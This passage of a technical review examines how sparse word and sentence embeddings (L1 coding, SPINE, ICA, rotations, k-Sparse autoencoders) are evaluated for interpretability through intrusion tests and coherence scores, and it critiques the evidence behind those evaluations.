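The squared penalty produces no zeros because its pull weakens as a value shrinks, while the L1 penalty pulls equally hard on values of any size. The limit of k = 2 leaves the two largest values unchanged. The L1 penalty subtracts 0.3 from both, so the first, which was twice the second, becomes three and a half times as large. This distorts how strongly each property seems to apply, especially for faint properties. However, the L1 penalty allows the number of active dimensions to vary between items, so a word with five values above 0.3 keeps all five dimensions active.

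This one-step rule is exact only if the atoms are perpendicular. If they overlap, programs apply it repeatedly, each time to the remainder of the vector after subtracting the other atoms' current contributions. For the cat on the suitcase, with λ = 0.1, this gives 0.43 for "cat" and 0.93 for "lying down". Both values are about 0.07 too low, but these are the right two atoms, whereas the single top-k step chose "kitchen" over "cat". With the penalty, "kitchen" stays at zero because its dot product with the remainder is 0.095, just under the threshold. Raising λ to 0.74 would set "cat" to zero as well.

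The L1 penalty has a further weakness when two atoms are nearly identical. A value of 1.0 on one incurs the same penalty as 0.5 on each, so which one gets used depends on small accidents. Xia and Zhu (2023), in *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, object that L1 methods tend to pick one word from a group of closely related words largely arbitrarily.

### Five methods for words

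Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, began with counts of how often words occur together on web pages. They compressed the counts into 2,000 numbers for each of 35,560 words and then looked for a non-negative code A and a dictionary D:

$$\min_{A,\,D}\ \sum_i \Big(\lVert x_i - a_i D\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert a_i\rVert_1\Big), \qquad a_{ij}\ge 0, \quad \lVert d_j\rVert_2\le 1$$

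In the 300-dimensional sparse code, the average word had 29 active dimensions. The comparison was with singular value decomposition (SVD), which packs as much information as possible into a few dense dimensions. In the SVD vectors, the nearest neighbours of "pear" were sensible (mango, plum, cranberry, blueberry and melon), but the highest-scoring words on the strongest dimension for "pear" were "action", "records", "government", "record" and "search". In the sparse code, the top words on the strongest dimension for "pear" were raspberry, peach, pear, mango and melon, and a much weaker dimension listed trees. The dense vectors therefore contained the information about fruit, but no single dimension showed it.

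Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, applied nearly the same objective to already trained word vectors, such as those from GloVe and word2vec. In their main version, they dropped the non-negativity requirement. The sparse vectors were ten or twenty times as long as the originals, and more than 90% of their entries were zero. They chose the settings whose sparse vectors did best on a word similarity task.

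Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning*, added the penalty to the training of word2vec because a separate sparse-coding step afterwards needs so much memory that it is hard to use on very large collections of text. Ordinary training makes many small, noisy adjustments that keep moving values away from zero, so they averaged the adjustments over time and set a value to zero whenever the average was below a threshold, much as in the soft-threshold rule. About 90% of the values in their vectors were zero. The vectors did as well as dense ones on average over four benchmarks, though somewhat worse on analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to France".

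Subramanian and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty in SPINE, for two reasons. To reach a similar level of coherence, they needed such a strong penalty that reconstruction suffered badly. The penalty also takes no account of how activity is spread over the dimensions. Suppose that four words all have the code (0, 1). The first dimension is useless and the second says the same about every word. If two of the words have (1, 0) instead, the code separates them into two groups, but the L1 cost is 4 in both cases. (The reconstruction error would normally count against the useless version, so this is a complaint about the penalty taken alone. Subramanian and colleagues do say that they saw similar trends in their experiments.)

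SPINE is an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions and values between 0 and 1. It adds two penalties to the training loss. The first applies when a dimension's average value over all words exceeds a target of 0.15, which discourages dimensions that are active for every word. A dimension with the value 0.15 for every word would still incur no penalty, so the second penalty, z(1 − z), pushes each value z towards 0 or 1. Large values therefore don't shrink as they do under L1, but the values are less informative about how strongly a dimension applies to a word.

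*Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) went back to the L1 penalty but fixed the dictionary in advance. Its atoms are the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words, plus eleven directions for grammar, such as the average noun, so each dimension has a name from the start. "Carbon", for example, is encoded as 0.79 of "nitrogen" plus 0.3 of "fossil" and smaller amounts of "wood", "atoms" and others. But the names don't always describe what the dimensions do. The highest-scoring words on the "shall" dimension are "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", so it seems to reflect a legal or archaic tone. The code also loses information. With about 20 active dimensions per word, accuracy on an analogy test fell from 88% to 20%.

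### The word intrusion test

To test a dimension, an experimenter takes the four words with the highest values on it and adds an intruder from the bottom half of the same ranking. The intruder must also be in the top tenth on some other dimension, so that it isn't merely a rare or odd word. A judge sees the five words in random order and picks the one that doesn't belong. A judge who guesses will be right 20% of the time, or 17% in the version by Murphy and colleagues, which used five top words and an intruder. One of their items was "bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet".

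The test takes little work, and nobody has to agree on a name for each dimension. It covers only the weakest of the three claims about meaning, that the top-ranked items have something in common. Even when a dimension is active on 3,000 words, whether it passes depends on only four of them.

Faruqui and colleagues gave three judges 100 items made from dense vectors and 100 made from their sparse vectors. The judges were right 57% of the time on the dense items (61, 53 and 56%) and 71% on the sparse ones (71, 70 and 72%). Faruqui and colleagues describe this in the text as a rise in agreement between judges, but label the figures as accuracy in their table. Agreement rose less, from 70% to 77%, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, rose from 0.40 to 0.45.

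This is decent evidence, but the sample was small and favourable. If the three answers to an item count as one observation, the 14-point gain is about twice its standard error. Faruqui and colleagues also tested only the 25 dimensions with the highest variance from each of four sets of vectors. In the sets with 3,000 sparse dimensions, that is less than 1% of the dimensions, and the result may not hold for the rest.

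Subramanian and colleagues ran a larger test. They drew 300 dimensions at random for each kind of vector, gave each item to three online workers, and took the majority answer. The workers found the intruder in 68% of the SPINE items built on GloVe and 75% of those built on word2vec, against 23% and 26% for the original vectors. All three workers gave the same answer on 47% and 48% of the SPINE items, and on 22% and 18% of the original ones. If everyone guessed, all three would agree on 4% of items and at least two on 52%, so agreement between two or more workers on 76% of the GloVe items is less impressive than it sounds.

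Here are the main results side by side, as the percentage of items on which people found the intruder:

| Test | Dense vectors | Method of Faruqui and colleagues | Tester's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues, 300 dimensions | 46 | not tested | 92 |
| Faruqui and colleagues | 57 | 71 | (same) |
| Subramanian and colleagues, GloVe | 23 | 28 | 68 |
| Subramanian and colleagues, word2vec | 26 | 42 | 75 |
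| Templeton | 31 | 77 | 80 |

In every row, the sparse vectors beat the dense ones. But the same sparse method scores from 28% to 77%, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the test. Differences in study design explain some of this variation. Subramanian and colleagues gave the older method 1,000 dimensions to match SPINE, whereas Faruqui and colleagues had used 3,000 for input vectors of the same length. Templeton removed capitalised words and didn't require the intruder to rank high on another dimension. One of the resulting items, "beetle, insect, devote, bee, ants", is easy.

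The choice of settings may matter as much. Subramanian and colleagues tuned SPINE with an automatic measure of coherence, chosen because it correlates with human judgements, and only capped the reconstruction error. They ran the competing method with its inventors' recommended settings, which came from a word similarity task. Only SPINE was therefore tuned for something close to the test used to compare the two methods. I don't think this explains a gap of 33 to 40 points by itself, but these numbers don't show how much of the gap comes from SPINE's design.

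More sparsity does not always help. Murphy and colleagues kept the penalty fixed and varied the number of dimensions. As the dimensions increased from 50 to 300 to 1,000, the share of active values fell from 18% to 10% to 5%, while the workers' success rate rose from 72% to 92% and then fell to 86%. In SPINE, using 2,000 or more dimensions made the top words more coherent but severely reduced performance on classification tasks.

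Templeton also showed some judges the dimension's name as a hint, for example "ant" for the insects above, and success rose from 80% to 84%. We would expect a small gain when most items are already easy, and the gain suggests that the names usually fit the top words.

Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024), in *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, repeated the test for SPINE on French news, with a vocabulary of 323,000 words instead of the original 15,000. Nineteen master's students saw three top words and an intruder. They confidently picked the right word in only 36% of the tasks, and in another 20% they hesitated between the right word and a wrong one. Kappa was 0.26. The students could also answer that all the words fitted together, which lowers the score compared with a forced choice and so explains part of the drop from 68–75%. Prouteau and colleagues also point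 to the larger vocabulary.

A dimension can also pass the test and then disappear when someone retrains the model. Xia and Zhu trained SPINE twice and found that the top five dimensions overlapped by only 7%. Prouteau and colleagues found that, in English corpora, usually more than 80% of a word's nearest neighbours in SPINE changed between runs, compared with 38–50% in word2vec. Part of this instability comes from the word2vec vectors that SPINE takes as input.

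### Replacing the judges with a distance

Human judges are slow and cost money, so Sun and colleagues proposed an automatic version, DistRatio. For each dimension i, it compares the average distance from the intruder to the five top words with the average distance between the top words themselves:

$$\text{DistRatio} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\text{distance from intruder to top words}}{\text{distance among top words}}$$

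A score of 1 means that the intruder is no farther away than the top words are from one another. Three groups have used the measure on the method of Faruqui and colleagues, among them Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*:

| Test | Distance | Dense vectors | Method of Faruqui and colleagues | Best other method listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, word2vec | Euclidean | 1.09 | 1.24 | 1.55 (Murphy and colleagues) |
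| Xia and Zhu, GloVe | Euclidean | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.27 (their own) |
| Park and colleagues, word2vec | cosine | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.60 (rotation) |
| Park and colleagues, GloVe | cosine | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.29 (rotation) |

The sparse vectors score better than the dense ones with Euclidean distance but worse with cosine distance, although people in three separate tests found the sparse dimensions more coherent. The corpora also differ, but the cosine version may have a flaw. Two words in a long sparse code usually share few active dimensions, so if the distances come from each model's own vectors, even a dimension's top words can be far apart. If two top words share only the dimension under test, and it accounts for a fifth of each word's squared length, their cosine is 0.2 and their distance is 0.8. An intruder that shares no active dimensions with them is at distance 1, so the ratio of its distance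 to theirs is only 1.25, however clear the dimension is to a reader.

Non-negativity may have helped the method of Murphy and colleagues score highly, as Sun and colleagues suggest, but that method also had a vocabulary of only the 40,000 most frequent words, while the others had nearly 389,000.

### Sparsity or the choice of axes

Park and colleagues' rotated vectors have no exact zeros and no extra dimensions. If their dimensions are still readable, strict sparsity isn't necessary for interpretability.

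Their method comes from psychology, where researchers rotate the results of questionnaires until each question depends mainly on one underlying trait. For a table of word vectors with entries λ_ij (word i, dimension j), it looks for the rotation that minimises

$$(1-\kappa)\sum_i\sum_{j\ne l}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{il}^2 \;+\; \kappa\sum_j\sum_{i\ne l}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{lj}^2$$

The first part is high when a word has large values on several dimensions at once, and the second is high when a dimension has large values for several words. The number κ sets the balance between them. For the snow caption of the previous section, the first part is 0 on the original axes, where the caption's values are (1, 0), and 0.5 on the axes turned by 45°, where they are (0.71, 0.71).

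A rotation leaves every cosine between words unchanged, so when the rotated vectors are compared with the original dense ones, only the selection of top words and intruders can change the score. For word2vec, rotation raised the score from 1.26 to 1.60, and the top words of one rotated dimension were "paintings", "portraits", "painting", "drawings" and "painter". The comparison with the sparse vectors is much less convincing because of the problem with cosine distance.

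But the rotation also encourages a form of sparsity. The first part of its criterion rewards words that have a few large values and many small ones, though it doesn't require exact zeros. When Park and colleagues set κ to 1, so that only the second part counted, the score reached just 1.30. Concentrating each word on a few dimensions evidently produced most of the improvement in the score.

Independent component analysis (ICA) also finds sparse dimensions, although it has no sparsity penalty. It first rescales the data so that all dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then rotates them until the values on each dimension are as far from a bell curve as possible. It does this because a mixture of many independent sources tends towards a bell curve, so a direction with a very different distribution is probably close to a single source. A dimension on which most words are near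 zero and a few are very high is far from a bell curve, so ICA readily finds dimensions of this kind.

*Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (Musil and Mareček, 2022) tested the top and bottom of all 512 dimensions in this way. People found the intruder in 42% of cases for ICA and 31% for the original word2vec vectors. Both figures are below SPINE's 68–75%, but about 70% of the ICA dimensions had characteristic words at one end only. If one end of every dimension is noise and people guess there, 42% overall corresponds to about 64% at the meaningful end. That is close to SPINE's result, though the corpora and judges were different.

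Musil and Mareček also gave the test to the language model GPT-3.5, which found the intruder in 46% of cases for ICA, 28% for word2vec and 27% for principal component analysis (PCA). PCA also picks new axes, choosing those with the most variance, but it scored no better than word2vec, so choosing axes by a rule is not enough to make them interpretable. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) also reports better intrusion scores for ICA than for PCA, using GloVe vectors with a vocabulary of 400,000 words.

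There is some evidence that such axes recur in different data. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, ran ICA separately on word vectors for seven languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. They used translations only afterwards, to match up the axes. Axes for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals appeared in each language. Matching picks the best pairs, so it always finds some resemblance, but PCA axes matched in the same way corresponded much less well.

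Word embeddings seem to become easier to interpret when each word has large values on only a few axes, and an L1 penalty is one way to find such axes. Exact zeros also make the vectors easier to read and store. Adding dimensions makes room for more properties than the dense vector has positions, which a rotation cannot do. None of these studies had the same people judge rotated and sparse vectors made from the same words, so it remains unclear how much the extra dimensions help.

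### What changes with sentences

An experimenter working with word embeddings can rank the entire vocabulary on a dimension. If the top four of 15,000 words are "villages", "hamlet", "villagers" and "village", no other word in the vocabulary scores higher. Sentences cannot all be listed, so an experimenter can only rank those in a particular corpus, and a different kind of sentence may rank highest in another corpus.

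The rule of choosing an intruder from the bottom half of the tested dimension and the top tenth of another also stops working. In Shin and Kim's autoencoder, the average dimension is active on about 0.3% of sentences. The bottom half of its ranking is therefore an arbitrary selection from the sentences tied at zero, and the top tenth of another dimension consists almost entirely of zeros too. Very sparse word vectors already have this problem, since half of the top tenth is zero when 5% of values are active. An experimenter would have to choose an intruder that is zero on the tested dimension and clearly active on another.

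A sentence also conveys several things at once. Words have more than one property too, but the property shared by four names of fruit is obvious. Four captions about things lying down might describe two brown dogs on a red couch, a man on a beach, a suitcase on a bed and a cat on a car. They differ in number, colour, place and kind of object. A judge might pick the suitcase as the intruder because it is the only one that isn't alive, and the dimension would fail the test although its top captions share a property. A dimension can also pass by mistake. If the intruder is a news headline among photo captions, judges will find it by its style, whatever the dimension responds to. An intruder should therefore resemble the top sentences in length, source and general topic.

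Finally, the top sentences can all share a word, or even a whole template such as "a close-up of a … on a …", so a judge can spot the intruder by matching words, without considering what the sentences mean. This is less of a problem with a list of top words, which may contain several forms of one word, such as "inhibitor", "inhibitors" and "inhibition" in the vectors of Murphy and colleagues, but can't repeat the same word. Using an intruder that contains the shared word, such as "a crew laying pipe along a road" among the captions with "laying", would block this shortcut. If judges still pick it out, they have recognised the posture that the other captions share, although the dimension itself might still respond only to the word.

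## Ranking sentences on each dimension and scoring their coherence

A program can score a dimension's coherence by comparing its top-ranked sentences with one another, without an intruder or a human judge. Trifonov and colleagues tested sparse sentence embeddings this way because they considered intrusion tests slow and expensive. They trained dense and sparse versions of one small network, ranked unseen sentences on every dimension, and measured how similar the top ten were to one another. Some sparse versions scored higher than the dense one, and others scored lower.

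### The network and its two corpora

The network is an autoencoder made of two gated recurrent units (GRUs). The first GRU reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a list of 500 numbers, called its state. At each word it computes candidate values c between −1 and 1 and gates g between 0 and 1, and blends the candidates into the old state h:

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,c_t$$

The first GRU's state after the last word is the sentence embedding. The second GRU is trained to reproduce the sentence from this embedding, choosing each word from a vocabulary of 20,000. Training lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct word. The k-Sparse and Sparsemax versions have a sparse layer between the two GRUs, while the k-SVD version recodes the finished dense embeddings into 2,000 dimensions.

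Trifonov and colleagues trained the models separately on two corpora. One has more than 500,000 sentences of film dialogue, of which they set aside 50,000 for validation and 50,000 for testing. The other has more than 600,000 captions from MS COCO, a collection of photographs with five human-written captions each. The captions' language is narrow in range, since nearly all of them name some objects and describe their arrangement. All the coherence scores below come from validation sentences.

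### How the score works

For each dimension d, the program sorts the validation sentences by their value on d, takes the n highest, and averages the similarity over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{coh}(d) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{p=1}^{n-1}\,\sum_{q=p+1}^{n} \mathrm{sim}\big(x_d^{(p)},\, x_d^{(q)}\big)$$

x_d^(p) is the sentence with rank p on dimension d. With n = 10, there are 45 pairs. A model's score is the plain average over all its dimensions. This way of measuring coherence comes from research on topic models, programs that sort the vocabulary of a corpus into topics. A topic's coherence is the average relatedness of its top words.

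Trifonov and colleagues used three measures of similarity, each after removing stop words (very common words such as "the", "is" and "on"). The simplest is Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that two sentences share divided by the number of different words in both together. One dimension of the k-Sparse model with k = 15 ranks captions about water highest. Three of its top ten, with the words that remain, are:

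- "a black cat drinking water out of a water faucet": black, cat, drinking, water, faucet
- "a person stands on water skis in the water": person, stands, water, skis
- "a woman is on the water on water skis": woman, water, skis

The captions about the cat and the person share one word out of eight, which gives 0.125. The captions about the cat and the woman share one out of seven, or 0.14, and the two about water-skiers share two out of five, or 0.40. The average is 0.22, compared with 0.05 for random pairs of captions.

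The second measure is the cosine between bag-of-words vectors, which count how often each word occurs. All three captions contain "water" twice, so it contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to each dot product. The three cosines are 0.53, 0.58 and 0.77, which average 0.63. Repeating a shared word therefore raises this measure a good deal but does not change Jaccard similarity.

Both measures treat "boat" and "ship" as unrelated, and even "boat" and "boats" as different words. Matt Kusner and colleagues (2015) designed the third measure, the Word Mover's Distance, to fix this. It spreads a weight of 1 over the words of each sentence and finds the way to move one sentence's weight onto the other's words that gives the smallest total, where each move adds the weight moved times the distance between the two words' word2vec vectors. For the two water-skiers, 60% of the weight is already on shared words and doesn't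 have to move. If the other 40% had to travel a distance of 3, the total would be 1.2. Trifonov and colleagues put a minus sign in front, so that a higher score, closer to zero, means more similar sentences. Moving weight between related words adds little to the total, but identical words add nothing, so this measure also favours shared wording.

### Results on captions and dialogue

The table gives the scores based on the Word Mover's Distance. The "random active" columns use ten sentences drawn at random from those with a nonzero value on the dimension.

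| Code | Captions, top 10 | Captions, random active | Dialogue, top 10 | Dialogue, random active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 500 dimensions | −3.00 | −3.12 | −1.85 | −2.02 |
| k-SVD, k = 100 | −3.08 | −3.11 | −1.99 | −2.01 |
| k-SVD, k = 15 | −2.86 | −3.06 | −1.88 | −1.98 |
| k-Sparse, k = 100 | −3.02 | −3.09 | −2.01 | −2.08 |
| k-Sparse, k = 15 | −2.86 | −3.01 | −1.76 | −1.98 |
| Sparsemax, temperature 10 | −3.25 | −3.31 | −2.01 | −1.96 |
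| Random pairs from the corpus | −3.12 | | −2.06 | |

On the captions, both methods with k = 15 score 0.26 above random pairs, roughly twice the dense embedding's margin of 0.12. With k = 100, however, both score slightly below the dense embedding.

The dialogue results are weaker. At k = 15, k-Sparse beat the dense embedding by 0.09, but k-SVD fell just short of it. Trifonov and colleagues tested eleven sparse codes, with four values of k each for k-Sparse and k-SVD and three temperatures for Sparsemax. Only k-Sparse with k = 15 beat the dense embedding on all three similarity measures. At k = 20, it did better than the dense embedding on the Word Mover's Distance but slightly worse on the other two.

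Sparsemax scored below the dense embedding on both corpora at every temperature. On the captions, its top-ranked sentences were even less similar to each other than random pairs. Trifonov and colleagues attribute the poor result to the fixed total of Sparsemax values, which lets a sentence get a high value on one dimension merely because it lacks other features. The averaging may also contribute, because every dimension counts equally. A dimension active on only a few odd sentences affects the average as much as one active on thousands, so odd sentences would count for far more in this average than in a random draw from the corpus.

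In these results, sparsity makes the top-ranked sentences more alike only with a low k and a suitable method, and the gain is larger for captions than for film dialogue.

The figures also only partly support Trifonov and colleagues' conclusion that building sparsity into training makes the dimensions more interpretable than adding it afterwards. k-Sparse beats k-SVD on the dialogue for every k below 100, but on the captions the two are level at k = 15 and only 0.03 apart at k = 20.

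A newer study found the same trend with k on a much stronger embedding model. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on SimLM embeddings of 8.8 million passages. SimLM is a model for search. For each dimension, they gave the language model GPT-4.1 mini the nine top-ranked passages and one random passage on which the dimension was zero. GPT-4.1 mini picked out the random passage, or intruder, in 76% of cases at k = 128, 81% at k = 64 and 86% at k = 32. Guessing would give 10%. They report no such test for SimLM's own dense dimensions, so the result shows only that sparser codes did better than less sparse ones. A random passage is also an easy intruder, because it will usually be about an unrelated topic.

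### Beyond the top ten

The top ten sentences are a small fraction of those that activate a dimension. With k = 15 and 500 dimensions, the average k-Sparse dimension is active on 3% of sentences, or about 1,500 of the 50,000 validation sentences from films. Trifonov and colleagues sampled active sentences at random to find out how far the coherence extends beyond the top ten.

Coherence falls steeply outside a dimension's top ten sentences. Random pairs of captions score −3.12. The k-Sparse dimensions score 0.26 higher than that among their top ten captions, but only 0.11 higher among random captions that activate them. On the dialogue, the gains over the dense model's random sample (−2.02) are 0.26 and 0.04. Trifonov and colleagues found some dimensions where the pattern was recognisable in all active sentences, but the averages suggest that these are a minority.

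The dense dimensions provide a check. Practically all their values are non-zero, so their "random active" sentences are just random sentences and should score the same as random pairs. They do on the captions. On the dialogue they score −2.02 instead of −2.06. The difference is probably sampling error in the random-pair score, which Trifonov and colleagues estimated from only 500 pairs, whereas the dense sample has 45 pairs for each of 500 dimensions.

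This also means that random active sentences can't be used to compare sparse codes with dense ones. A dense dimension always gets the random score, even if its values rise perfectly in line with some property. Comparisons among sparse codes have a milder form of the same problem, because dimensions that are active less often can easily get higher scores. Suppose that a corpus has ten equally common topics. If a dimension is active on all the sentences of one topic, every pair of active sentences shares a topic, but if it covers five topics, only a fifth of the pairs do.

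*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) shows this effect. It uses the same pairwise average but applies it to all active sentences and measures similarity with Sentence-BERT. Scores are expressed in standard deviations above the average pair in the corpus, so that different corpora can be compared. Across seven language models, dimensions from independent component analysis were active on 100% of sentences and scored between 0.01 and 0.06. A TopK autoencoder scored about 0.31 on the model where its dimensions were active on 20% of sentences, but about 0.06 on the two models where they were active on more than 40%. The paper's own autoencoder penalizes dimensions that are active too often. Its dimensions were active on 8 to 10% of sentences and scored between 0.35 and 0.47. They may well be clearer, but part of their advantage must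 come from being active less often. The paper reports activation rates next to the scores, so readers can at least see this.

How often dimensions are active doesn't explain the difference between k-SVD and k-Sparse, though. At k = 15, the average k-SVD dimension is active on only 0.75% of sentences, which should make its active captions more coherent, yet a random sample of them is less coherent than k-Sparse's (−3.06 against −3.01). The reason may be that k-SVD allows negative values, and the random sample is drawn from all sentences with nonzero values. If half the active values were negative and the two ends of a dimension had nothing in common, only about half of the sampled pairs would come from the same end. The observed gain of 0.06 over random pairs would then correspond to about 0.12 within one end, about the same as for k-Sparse. Sampling the positive and negative sentences separately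 would show whether this is the reason.

A dimension may still be meaningful at lower values even if its coherence falls there. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, studied sparse autoencoders inside a small language model. They took four text excerpts from the same tenth of a dimension's activation range and added an intruder on which the dimension was zero. They did the test themselves on 56 dimensions and found the intruder in 78% of cases for the highest tenth and 65% on average, where guessing gives 20%. Language models also did worse on the lower tenths, but still clearly better than chance. These excerpts had the activating words highlighted, which makes a weakly active feature easier to spot than in a whole sentence.

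### What the sparse codes lose

Trifonov and colleagues report that reconstruction errors, such as "buses" in place of "cars", become more common as k falls, and that the sparse networks finish training with a higher loss. They give no loss figures, so it is unclear how much reconstruction worsens with each gain in coherence.

Trifonov and colleagues do give figures for other tasks. They ran eleven tests from *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018), a standard set, on the models trained on film dialogue. In each test, a simple classifier receives only the embeddings and has to predict, for example, whether a review is positive. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on six of the tests. The first column of figures, from Conneau and Kiela, is for a sentence vector made by averaging ready-made GloVe word vectors.

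| Task | Averaged GloVe | Dense | k-SVD, k = 15 | k-Sparse, k = 20 | k-Sparse, k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews, 2 classes (CR) | 78.7 | 66.0 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 67.6 |
| Film reviews, 2 classes (SST2) | 80.3 | 60.6 | 57.3 | 58.4 | 62.2 |
| Film reviews, 5 classes (SST5) | 44.7 | 29.0 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 30.1 |
| Film reviews, 2 classes (MR) | 77.4 | 59.4 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 58.2 |
| Type of question, 6 classes (TREC) | 83.0 | 77.6 | 70.2 | 75.6 | 76.8 |
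| Entailment, 3 classes (SICK-E) | 78.5 | 75.5 | 59.7 | 68.2 | 72.5 |

With k = 15, k-Sparse scores 1.2 to 1.6 points higher than the dense embedding on the first three tasks and lower on the other eight. The k-SVD codes score lower than the dense embedding on all eleven tasks at every k, despite having 2,000 dimensions.

Trifonov and colleagues conclude that SST2 and SST5 "clearly benefit" from sparsity, which seems too strong. At k = 20, 50 and 100, k-Sparse does worse than the dense embedding on SST2, SST5 and product reviews. If sparsity were responsible for the benefit, k = 20 should show some of it, but its SST2 score is almost four points below that of k = 15. Differences between training runs could explain that gap.

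*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) reports results for several untrained encoders, each run with five random seeds, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points on CR and 0.3 to 0.5 on SST2. A gain of 1.5 points is larger than that, but a trained network probably varies more from run to run than an untrained one.

The embeddings were also weak to begin with. On two-class film reviews, the dense autoencoder's accuracy is about ten points above chance, compared with about thirty for averaged GloVe vectors. Trifonov and colleagues acknowledge the low accuracy and point to the small network and limited training data. It isn't clear whether their results carry over to embeddings that capture sentiment well.

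Sparsity most clearly hurts performance on sentence similarity. For the STS14 task, SentEval computes the cosine between two embeddings without training a classifier and compares it with human ratings. The dense embedding reaches a correlation of 0.42. The correlation for k-Sparse is 0.37 at k = 100, 0.32 at k = 50, 0.25 at k = 20 and 0.23 at k = 15, while all the k-SVD codes are between 0.16 and 0.18. A trained classifier can compensate for much of the change in distances between sentences, but a search engine that ranks by cosine can't.

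These comparisons mix the effect of sparsity with a general loss of information. Prokhorov and colleagues, whose sparse codes mostly matched dense ones in classification, avoided this problem by comparing only models with similar reconstruction loss. Sparse codes used only to explain dense vectors must still reproduce those vectors well. When Park, Kim and Ko searched with the rebuilt vectors, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten) fell from 0.411 to 0.371 at k = 128. It fell by a fifth, to 0.328, at k = 32, the sparsest code and the one that did best on their intrusion test.

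### Shared words and removed words

On the captions, Trifonov and colleagues found that unrelated groups usually score below −3, groups with related subjects or objects between −2.8 and −2.2, and groups with nearly the same meaning or a long shared opening around −2 or higher. They show eight dimensions of the k-Sparse model with k = 15:

| What the top ten captions share | Score |
|---|---|
| "a person is surfing" | −1.47 |
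| "water" | −2.21 |
| "person riding" | −2.21 |
| "laying" | −2.32 |
| "holding" | −2.77 |
| mostly parked vehicles | −2.83 |
| nothing obvious | −3.12 |
| "there is a" | −3.47 |

The last dimension is as clear as any other, since all ten captions begin with the same three words, but it scores well below random pairs because the measure ignores stop words. "There is a brown box on the toilet" and "there is a blender with a green mixture in it" have a Jaccard similarity of 0.21 if all words count and 0 without the stop words. Keeping the stop words would create a different problem, because nearly every caption contains "a". Trifonov and colleagues point out this case. Removing stop words probably matters more for film dialogue, where a line such as "what are you doing?" consists almost entirely of them.

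The highest-scoring set consists of ten captions that all begin with "a person is surfing". Two of them differ only in whether the wave is "in the ocean" or "at the beach". As with "laying", the dimension could represent the scene or just the wording, and the score can't distinguish the two because shared words raise it in either case. Because each photograph has five captions, some near-duplicates are also likely to end up together on any dimension.

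The captions on the "holding" dimension suggest that it responds to the word itself. Trifonov and colleagues mention a dimension for people holding things, presumably this one, but the holder is a person in only four of the ten captions. The other holders include a vase, an oven and two glasses of red wine. Three of the ten captions also contain the typing error "holding holding". Such errors must be rare in the corpus, and repeating the word doesn't change the scene, so the repetition itself probably raised the dimension's value. Repetition may also have raised the values for "water", which occurs twice in seven of the ten captions on its dimension, and for "laying".

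One way to try to avoid the dependence on wording is to compare the codes instead of the text. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) does this for images. It treats each image as the set of its active dimensions and averages the Tversky index, a generalisation of Jaccard similarity, over all pairs of images on which a given dimension is active. No word list or outside embedding model can distort the result. But because the score depends only on the codes, two meaningless dimensions that were always active together would raise each other's scores.

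### Problems with the comparison

The gain over dense embeddings is hard to interpret, partly because Trifonov and colleagues put the dense dimensions at a disadvantage by ranking only their positive end. The numbers in a GRU's state run from −1 to 1, and there is no reason for a property to be at the top of a dimension rather than the bottom. If half the dense dimensions with a clear pattern had it at the bottom, the score would miss them. It would be fairer to score both ends of each dimension and keep the better score, as long as sparse codes with negative values were scored the same way.

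The number of dimensions is a particular problem for k-SVD. With 2,000 dimensions and k = 15, each dimension can specialise in a much narrower group of sentences than it could in a 500-dimensional code. Testing a dense autoencoder with 2,000 dimensions, or k-SVD with 500, would show how much of the gain on the captions is due to the number of dimensions.

An average over dimensions doesn't show how the gain is distributed. If every unclear dimension scored −3.12 and every clear one −2.32, like "laying", the k-Sparse average of −2.86 would mean that about a third of the dimensions were clear, and the dense average of −3.00 would mean that 15% were. But the same averages could result from a slight improvement in all dimensions, none of which a person could name. A histogram of the 500 scores would distinguish these cases. A dimension active on fewer than ten validation sentences is also scored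 on fewer pairs, as few as one, but counts as much as any other in the average. Le Bail and colleagues use a weighted average instead.

Trifonov and colleagues report no error bars, but the spread between dimensions probably adds little uncertainty to the averages. The eight published scores have a standard deviation of about 0.6, which would give an average over 500 dimensions a standard error of about 0.03. The difference of 0.14 between k-Sparse and dense on the captions is much larger than this, but the difference of 0.03 between dense and k-SVD on the dialogue is about the same size. The variation between training runs is unknown, and in SPINE, the method for sparse word vectors, retraining changed most of the top dimensions.

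The experiment also has no random sparse code for comparison. Such a code would show how coherent the top-ranked sentences become when a method switches off most positions without learning which to keep.

### Whether readers would agree with the score

Trifonov and colleagues checked the score against human judgment only by comparing it with their own impression of the dimensions. The two matched, apart from cases like "there is a". To justify the score more generally, they cite earlier studies in which the coherence of topics correlated well with human ratings. Those studies were about lists of words, and later work on topic models gives reason to be careful even with word lists.

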